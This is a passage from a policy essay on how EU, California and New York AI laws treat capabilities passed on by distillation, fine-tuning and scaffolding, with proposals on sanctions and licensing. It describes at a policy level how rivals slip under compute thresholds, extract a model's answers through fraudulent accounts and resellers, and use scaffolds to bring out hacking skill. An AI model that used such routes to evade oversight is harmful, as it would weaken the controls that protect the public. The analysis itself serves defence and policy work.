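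If the flaw-finder's training compute counted, the student's total would exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the law would presume systemic risk. The Commission doesn't explain why it is excluded, but one sensible reason is that counting it would put even a tiny translation model distilled from the flaw-finder in the same class as the flaw-finder. However, the exclusion also removes the only figure in the calculation large enough to indicate that the student had an exceptionally capable teacher.

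The rival could avoid even the basic duties by starting from a downloaded model. Suppose that model took 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the rival adds 10²³ by training it on the flaw-finder's answers. The total is still 10²⁴, and the student might be just as good at finding flaws. But the rival has modified an existing model using a ninth of its original compute, so under the one-third test the rival is not a provider. This case is more realistic, since DeepSeek made the student models it distilled from R1 this way.

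The rules may be stricter for a student made by the flaw-finder's own provider. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. The flaw-finder's systemic-risk duties might therefore also apply to a small version that the provider distils from it, but not to an identical model from the rival. It is less clear whether they would apply if the provider gave the small version its own pretraining run.

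The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took to train. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. This power is the EU's best chance of covering a capable student, but the Commission would have to find the student first, because providers are currently obliged to notify it when a model crosses a compute threshold. A student that was excellent at breaking into computer systems but mediocre at everything else might also fall short when compared with the most advanced models.

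### Scaffolds and the European Code of Practice

The software company has done no training, so it has no duties for the model under the one-third test. It has built what the Act calls an AI system, and the rules for systems depend mostly on their purpose. The strictest rules cover areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and don't apply until December 2027. A scaffold that reviews code for ordinary businesses probably falls outside these areas, however many flaws it finds. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would assess linked systems and agents as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting one product into several parts.

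The flaw-finder's provider therefore remains responsible for most of what the model can do inside a scaffold. Providers can show they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires signatories to test models for systemic risks with strong elicitation, which can include scaffolds, tools, extra computing power and fine-tuning. Their tests must match what the relevant malicious users could manage, as well as the scaffolds and tools expected in normal use. These requirements are a sensible response to results such as Booz Allen's, and a provider that tested only the bare flaw-finder would not meet them.

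But a provider can't test a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on a July 2026 meeting between signatories and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office explained that monitoring after release can include analysis of how people use a model, and that this analysis can inform the risk assessment. This should help providers notice when customers have built something unexpected around a model offered through an API. It will help much less with the flaw-finder, because the provider can't watch what happens to downloaded copies.

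The AI Office also told signatories that they may rely on the Code's marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This helps because a provider could otherwise cite the rival's distilled model as proof that the flaw-finding model adds little danger.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Amendments to the Act that summer delayed many rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.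 The guidelines still used the 10²³ threshold at the end of July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

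At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the flaw-finder is below both states' threshold. Neither its provider nor anyone who builds on it owes anything under these laws. To see how the two states treat derived models, suppose instead that the flaw-finder took ten times as much compute, or 3 × 10²⁶ operations. (The European results for the other three companies would stay the same.)

The provider is now a frontier developer. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage,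 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives similar criteria for the Californian law.

Counting later training prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting training into stages. If the first run took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning took another 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A developer must also publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers describe in their own plans how they decide what is substantial, which gives them considerable discretion.

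The security firm's position is less clear. Its fine-tuned copy took just over 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total to train, so the copy seems to be a frontier model. But New York's definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used only 10²³ operations, and the flaw-finder's provider used the rest, so the most natural reading is that the firm has no obligations under the law.

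That reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and sells the weights to another, which trains it with 6 × 10²⁵ more. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither company used 10²⁶. New York officials could reply that the second company must also count the original run, because the definition of a frontier model includes it. The text supports both arguments, and California's law is probably ambiguous in the same way, since New York modelled its definition on California's.

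The rival's student model reached only 1% of the threshold, so neither law covers it. The flaw-finder's provider seems to have no duty to report the rival's collection of answers as a safety incident. New York's list of incidents includes unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, but distillation doesn't involve access to weights. The provider would have to report the collection only if something worse followed, such as harm from one of the catastrophic risks.

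The software company has no obligations either, because it hasn't trained a model. But New York's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If the flaw-finder works out how to break into a hospital's network and a scaffold carries out the steps, the model has clearly contributed. A large developer that provides such a model should therefore consider scaffolds in its risk assessments, though the New York text gives much less guidance than the European Code on how to test them.

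New York's law also deals neatly with the problem of rising baselines. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if a similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general model. The flaw-finder's provider could therefore excuse an answer because it appears in a textbook, but not because the rival's free student model gives the same answer.

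### The clause New York dropped

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered distilled models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final amendments removed the distillation clause. Those amendments were part of a broader effort to match California's law, which never had such a clause.

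The clause might not have covered the rival anyway. Maiwald and colleagues' computing costs come to about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the student's 10²⁴ operations would cost about $3.3 million, below the $5 million floor. The rival might have spent millions more on the flaw-finder's answers, but it isn't clear that this spending would have counted as part of the student's compute cost.

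The 2025 bill also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A company that only distilled student models at $5 million each would have had to make about 20 before the bill applied to it. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models that the leading developers distilled from their own, and students made by rich competitors. Removing it therefore affected cheap imitators less than it first appears.

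The clause was unusual because it would have covered a student model on the basis of its teacher, even if the student used far less than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have had to prove which model was the teacher, and the dispute over GLM-5.3 shows how hard that can be when a developer denies the link or says nothing.

### California's vetoed bill

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further on fine-tuning and scaffolds. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter version of what became SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent the models from causing or enabling disasters.

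The developer's duty extended to every "covered model derivative", including unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The last category would include most scaffolds built on downloaded weights. For a flaw-finder trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the provider would have had to take precautions against what the security firm and the software company might do with their copies. Anyone who fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

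A provider that publishes weights could have met this duty only by taking precautions before release. For a dangerous enough model, that might have meant not publishing the weights, which supporters could reasonably regard as the point of the bill. For small developers of open-weight software, the bill would have made the legal risk of a release depend partly on what the largest developers chose to publish.

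Even SB 1047 would not have covered the rival's student model. The student contains none of the flaw-finder's weights, so it is not a copy, and its 10²⁴ training operations are far too few to make it a covered model on its own.

The table is for the larger flaw-finder, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 3 × 10²⁵, the European column would be the same, but nobody would have any obligations under the American laws or SB 1047.

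| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finder | Provider owes basic and systemic-risk duties | Provider owes frontier developer's duties | Provider owes duty of care |
| Security firm's fine-tuned copy (10²³) | Firm owes no model duties | Firm probably owes nothing | Flaw-finder's provider responsible |
| Rival's student (10²⁴) | Rival owes basic duties, or none if it modified a downloaded model; more if the Commission designates the student | Rival owes nothing | Rival owes nothing |
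| Unmodified copy in a scaffold | Software company owes no model duties, but may owe duties for the system | Software company owes nothing | Flaw-finder's provider responsible |

### Why a compute threshold can miss a capable student

These laws have the same weakness as the 2025 export rule on weights, because distillation avoids most of the computing that their thresholds measure. A student model trained with a thirtieth of its teacher's compute might come close to the teacher at the one skill a rival wants.

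In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation might then be necessary.

Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy solution. To cover the rival's student, legislators would have to set it below 10²⁴ operations. The Commission's guidelines estimate that one existing model with only a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. A threshold set comfortably below the student would therefore start to include models small enough to run on a phone, most of which are no use for hacking. The rival could still avoid it by training a smaller student on fewer, better-chosen answers.

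Testing what the student can do would distinguish it from a harmless model trained with the same compute. The AI Act allows the Commission to supplement the Act's compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. For the flaw-finder's student, the benchmark would have to measure skill at break-ins specifically, since an average over many subjects could hide the skill that justifies regulating it.

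## Should each route count as a regulated transfer?

Compute thresholds can miss a capable student model, and a law against theft can't reach a transfer that the provider permits. A government could instead treat distillation, fine-tuning or scaffolding as a transfer of the capability itself, much as the 2025 export rule treated sending weights abroad. The argument for doing so has five premises:

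1. Controls on AI aim to keep dangerous capabilities from certain people, companies or governments.
2. The route can give them such a capability without the weights.
3. It adds materially to what they could get anyway.
4. A rule can pick out these transfers without catching ordinary use.
5. The rule would prevent more harm than it causes.

Regulating a route as a transfer makes sense only if the route meets all five conditions. Distillation, fine-tuning and scaffolding fall short on different ones.

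### Who the controls are meant to stop

People who want action on distillation are mostly worried about the Chinese government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued in March 2026 that distillation concerns the state partly because of where the resulting models end up. It cited an analysis of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals, which found that the military was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. CNAS adds that a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

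Someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to open thousands of accounts and train a model, but they could download one that a company had distilled and published. Sanctions might discourage a Chinese company from making that model, but would not affect an American company that published an equally dangerous one.

The sanctions bills in Congress are also meant to protect American companies' investment, but that is not evidence that distillation transfers a dangerous capability.

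The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that distillation can deliver such a capability at least in part. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can't be used to steal a whole model, because it only speeds up or replaces some stages of a developer's own training. This is a good reason not to equate distillation with stealing the weights, but a partial copy could be enough for an attacker.

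Fine-tuning can also leave someone with a dangerous model, although the transfer may have happened earlier, when a developer published the weights. A scaffold gives little capability to someone who lacks a capable model to use with it, unless the scaffold itself contains attack tools or expert instructions.

### How much each route adds

The Chinese companies accused of distillation operate in one of the country's most competitive markets, and CNAS thinks it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to distil if it didn't benefit them. This is decent evidence that they gain something, but weaker evidence that they gain much, since even a small improvement could justify the modest cost. The improvement may also be in office work and barely affect the model's ability to break into networks.

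CNAS accepts that outsiders can't measure the gain from distillation directly, because they would need a Chinese developer's private data and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. It recommends smaller controlled experiments but doesn't want policymakers to wait for the results. IAPS also calls for a precautionary response, however much distillation currently helps. Toner thinks the size of the benefit is unclear from public information and that several other factors matter at least as much to Chinese progress.

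Precaution is easier to justify when the measure imposes little burden. American companies should probably warn each other about fraudulent accounts even if distillation adds little capability. Cutting a large Chinese company off from the American financial system would need better evidence.

The newest evidence suggests that safeguards against distillation have a real but limited benefit. The Business Times reports that they have slowed Moonshot as well as Z.ai, though Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects a reduction in distillation to affect the intermediate models that developers release between flagships. He thinks limits on rented computing will have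 a major effect on the flagships, because they need large pretraining runs.

Whether a route should count also depends on how soon attackers could get the same ability elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that open-weight models already exceed the capabilities that the 2025 rule on weights tried to restrict. Wherever that is true, distilling a closed model gives attackers little that they couldn't already get. But it was not true of building working attacks in the summer of 2026, when the best closed models were still well ahead in most tests.

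IAPS puts the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier. It also cites a British government assessment that frontier capabilities are doubling every four months, so an eight-month lag is two doublings. If a free model as good as the flaw-finder would appear in eight months anyway, stopping the rival from distilling it would delay attackers by eight months at most. Defenders could fix a lot of software in that time. But the lag may be short because of distillation, so stopping every distillation campaign could delay attackers much longer than stopping one.

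How much fine-tuning adds varies too much for a general rule. Training on a few hundred hacking exercises made no clear difference to gpt-oss, while fine-tuning with less than $80 of computing restored almost everything that filtering had removed from a protein model. Because free scaffolds are available, selling another general-purpose one will rarely make a material difference, but selling one built for attacks might.

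### Telling a transfer from ordinary work

AI developers distil models all the time. Toner notes that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial models in their research. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He argues that the problem is the abuse of APIs, through jailbreaking, hacking or false identities, and that officials should call it API abuse.

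The White House now makes a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology is unacceptable.

A rule on the technique would also have to define where distillation ends. Lambert describes a developer that uses GPT's answers to train a small model to convert PDF files into clean text. The developer then converts a huge number of files and trains a new model on the text. It is hard to say whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and an inspector who read the training data would find only the contents of the PDFs.

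CNAS thinks providers can tell unauthorised distillation from legitimate distillation by looking at the content of the prompts, who owns the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account is used over time. Intermediaries hide much of this information. "Transfer stations" resell unauthorised access to American models and mix distillation with ordinary customers' coding and translation requests. According to CNAS, the most popular reseller of Claude has completed over 50,000 transactions. The provider can still read the prompts but may not realise that 500 accounts belong to one campaign. The developer may see even less when customers use its model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises not to share their prompts with the developer.

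Even an accurate detector would accuse many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are distilling without permission. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

Distillers flagged: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

Honest customers flagged: 0.001 × 999,000 = 999

More than half the flagged accounts belong to honest users. This may be acceptable if the provider only asks those users for more information. A flag alone would be a poor basis for sanctions, which need further evidence about who is behind an account and what they did with the answers.

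Fine-tuning is harder to police because people can do it unobserved on their own computers. A licensing rule would therefore depend on hospitals, universities and hobbyists to report themselves, and the people of most concern wouldn't do so. Scaffolds are equally common, and their code mostly resembles other software. The exceptions include scaffolds built for attacks, some of which can already be distinguished under export law.

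### Whether a rule would do more good than harm

IAPS argues that companies can't stop unauthorised distillation by themselves. The companies named by Anthropic and OpenAI presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, and went ahead because the likely consequences were trivial compared with the value of the answers. Resellers earn more when they sell more access, so they have little reason to help stop it.

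In March IAPS proposed that the government consider putting the offenders on the Entity List and that NIST explore minimum standards of defence. It also wanted officials to assess sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That Act requires the President to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreign persons he identifies as responsible for certain serious thefts of trade secrets. IAPS admits that treating a large collection of a model's answers as a trade secret would be novel. In May it suggested amending H.R. 8283 to settle the point.

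In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado expects trade secret claims to be hard to win, partly because a company would struggle to prove that particular answers produced particular abilities in a rival's model. LawAI also questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Congress can leave that question open and create a separate offence, as H.R. 8283 would.

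CNAS would first have BIS list foreign resellers that help with distillation. It also wants the President to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He could then forbid Americans to provide AI services to named Chinese developers, and impose full financial sanctions if the distillation continued. The emergency order would cover a possible gap in the Entity List, which may not stop an American provider from answering a listed company's prompts. Increasing the penalties gradually would also give Chinese developers a reason to stop before they faced full sanctions.

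Maldonado supports a response but fears that companies with state backing would treat penalties as a cost of doing business. CNAS's own evidence gives her some support. CloseAI, a reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. But resellers can replace banned accounts much more easily than developers can replace thousands of advanced chips. A developer's loss of all its overseas computing power would be hard to dismiss as a business expense. Moonshot expects such a loss to stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, according to The Business Times.

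The Atlantic Council warns, based on experience with spyware, that companies will get round controls on named firms and countries. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are all on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties, but current export law let the subsidiaries buy the services. The Atlantic Council still favours controls, but wants them to cover resellers and owners throughout the market, follow individuals who move to new companies, screen investment and involve allies.

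Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and do serious damage. It says the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. When a model is distilled through an API, the provider plainly does see the evidence first. But it sees only the part of a campaign that runs through its own service, and it has no power to punish a company in Beijing.

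Measures against distillation could also make other dangers worse. Toner warns that a provider's security team might look for distillers when it should be looking for Chinese cyber attackers who use the same models. She prefers measures that help against both, such as sharing threat intelligence. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) describes one such measure, which would protect good-faith cooperation to counter theft as well as distillation.

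Lambert mainly fears that the government will in effect ban Chinese open-weight models because their developers distilled American ones. Academics and small American companies rely on these models, and he thinks it would take at least six months to build replacements that people adopted. IAPS's proposal is much narrower. It would stop federal agencies from using models made by companies based in countries such as China, with exemptions for research and national security.

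Companies that build on open models make a broader case. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is true of the flaw-finder, but the letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If attackers can use a new model faster than defenders can fix the flaws it finds, giving defenders access a few months early may be safer than publishing the weights immediately.

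There is also a case for letting distillation continue. The investor Kevin Xu, whose view Lambert relays, suggests that Chinese companies that depend on copying will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off might help America for a while but help China in the long run. However, CNAS expects AI to speed up AI research. If it does, a temporary lead could become self-reinforcing, and the long-run effect would matter less. Neither prediction has much evidence yet.

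### Four hard cases

Suppose a research group with a legitimate account posts 200,000 of the flaw-finder's answers on a public website, and the rival trains on them. The rival has never queried the flaw-finder or lied to its provider. Export rules exclude most published material, and the sanctions bills don't clearly cover a company that only downloads a file. The provider might accuse the group of breaking its terms, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether such terms mean much when people regularly violate them.

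Regulating this dataset as a transfer would threaten much ordinary research, because researchers often share model-written training data. A narrower restriction could cover only answers that are dangerous in themselves, such as working attacks on unpatched software. It would miss collections of harmless-looking answers that together improve a dangerous skill. That gap matters, but no one has shown how to recognise such collections without flagging many innocent ones.

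In another case, a university fine-tunes an open-weight model on published virology papers to help its own scientists. This may improve the model's answers to dangerous questions as well as useful ones. But the papers and the original model are public, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A search tool connected to the same papers might therefore help an attacker nearly as much as the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is also hard to call a transfer while the model stays inside the university.

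The answer could change if the university published the new weights, or if it trained the model on unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus. Officials could then test the finished model or restrict access to the measurements. Either step would address the danger more directly than requiring a licence to fine-tune, which would also apply to a model trained to summarise hospital records.

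All five premises could well be true of a contractor that builds a hacking scaffold for a foreign intelligence agency. The agency wants to break into networks, and is presumably paying because it can't easily get an equivalent elsewhere. The contractor knows what the scaffold is for, so officials don't have to infer its purpose from the code. A licence requirement would affect few other people, provided it kept the existing exemptions for reporting and repairing software flaws.

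Officials would need to test the scaffold with the best model the agency could plausibly connect to it, since a test with a poor model might show nothing. They should require a licence even if the agency only logs in to a copy on the contractor's server. The Atlantic Council's advice to track owners and key staff would help if the contractor tried to sell through a foreign subsidiary. An allied agency might get a licence easily, but a government could reasonably want to decide for itself whether to grant one.

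The last case is a provider that distils its own flaw-finding model and publishes the student model's weights. Distilling one's own model for release is normal. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image-generating model into smaller open-weight versions. The sanctions bills would not apply to the provider in this case, because there are no false accounts or broken terms and no foreign company is taking anything.

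However, if the student kept most of the flaw-finder's skill, this would be the most complete transfer of the four. Anyone could download the student, and the provider could never take it back. A government worried about dangerous capabilities rather than lost investment should care more about this than about an unauthorised student that a rival keeps on its own servers and uses to write office software.

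The open letter warns against "premature restrictions on open models". This is a strong objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to testing a particular student model for a particular danger before release. The provider could run those tests more easily than an outsider because it already has both the teacher and the student and knows how it trained them. It could release the student if the student added little to what people can already download.

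### What a rule could attach to

These cases differ in what makes the conduct dangerous, so a rule that works for one may be useless for another. A government could base its rule on the technique, the capability shown in tests, dishonest access to a model, the customer's identity or the final recipient. The customer and the recipient may differ, as when a subsidiary in Singapore buys API access for its parent in Beijing.

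| Basis of the rule | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Dangerous transfers along with a vast amount of harmless work | Training that nobody reports; distillation through several intermediate models | Very high, because officials would have to inspect ordinary research and software |
| Capability as tested | Dangerous models, however their developers made them | Models that officials don't know about; skills that a later scaffold brings out | Moderate for each model, but tests need repeating as scaffolds improve |
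| Dishonest access | Fraudulent accounts, stolen credentials and unauthorised resellers | Authorised distillation; published datasets; students of open-weight models | Mostly borne by providers, which must detect campaigns and share evidence |
| Customer identity | Customers from restricted countries or companies | Subsidiaries, resellers and false identities | High for providers with many small customers |
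| Recipient | Work for a known user with a dangerous purpose | Published models and unknown recipients | Investigations of ownership and intended use |

Regulating by technique is the worst of these options. It would require officials to inspect Google's Gemini Flash and the university's virology model while missing a rival that didn't report its training. The think tanks calling for action on distillation don't propose such a rule. Broad bans on dealing with China have a similar fault. Lawfare argues that Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut China off from American AI work would harm American innovation.

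Testing capability addresses the danger most directly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. That power could apply to a distilled student as easily as to its teacher. Officials would have to set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability, such as hacking or biology, and test each model inside a good scaffold. They would also need to find the model before its developer published the weights. They would have trouble finding models from small American developers in time, and an American law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing.

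A rule on dishonest access suits unauthorised distillation better, but H.R. 8283 defines the offence too loosely. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) objects that the definition relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a proposed alternative that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. Officials would also have to publish a summary of the evidence against each company they listed, and the law would protect open-source development and safety research.

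If federal sanctions required fraud, an academic who breached a clause while using their real name would not risk them. Neither would a rival that distilled the flaw-finder through an honest account, though the provider could close that account and sue. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because details of how a provider caught one distiller could help the next one avoid detection. A summary could still state who ran the accounts and roughly how many answers they took.

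Checking customers' identities is an older idea. In *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that AI developers and cloud companies verify their customers. This can involve a lot of work. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, for example, BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

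An AI provider may have millions of customers, whereas a data centre may have only a few that are big enough to matter. Checking who owns every account that spends $20 a month would be unreasonable. The provider could limit detailed checks to customers who send a very large number of requests or want access to its most dangerous capabilities. Distillers could then split their requests among small accounts, so the provider would still have to look for connections between accounts. The chip rule is a useful precedent for exempting low-risk customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because they don't pose the same threat.

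A rule based on the recipient works best when somebody is deliberately helping a known user. It would cover a contractor that builds a scaffold or fine-tunes a model to help a foreign agency with hacking. Existing controls on weapons assistance take this approach. Such a rule does little once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download them.

Sensible rules would therefore penalise large-scale fraudulent access, require licences for work that knowingly helps a dangerous recipient, and require tests of the most capable models before their weights are published. Distillation, fine-tuning and scaffolding would each sometimes fall under one of these rules, but no technique would count as a regulated transfer in itself. Foreign developers could still publish dangerous models that they had trained honestly or distilled from other open-weight models. The time before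 those models are published is mainly useful for patching software and preparing other defences.
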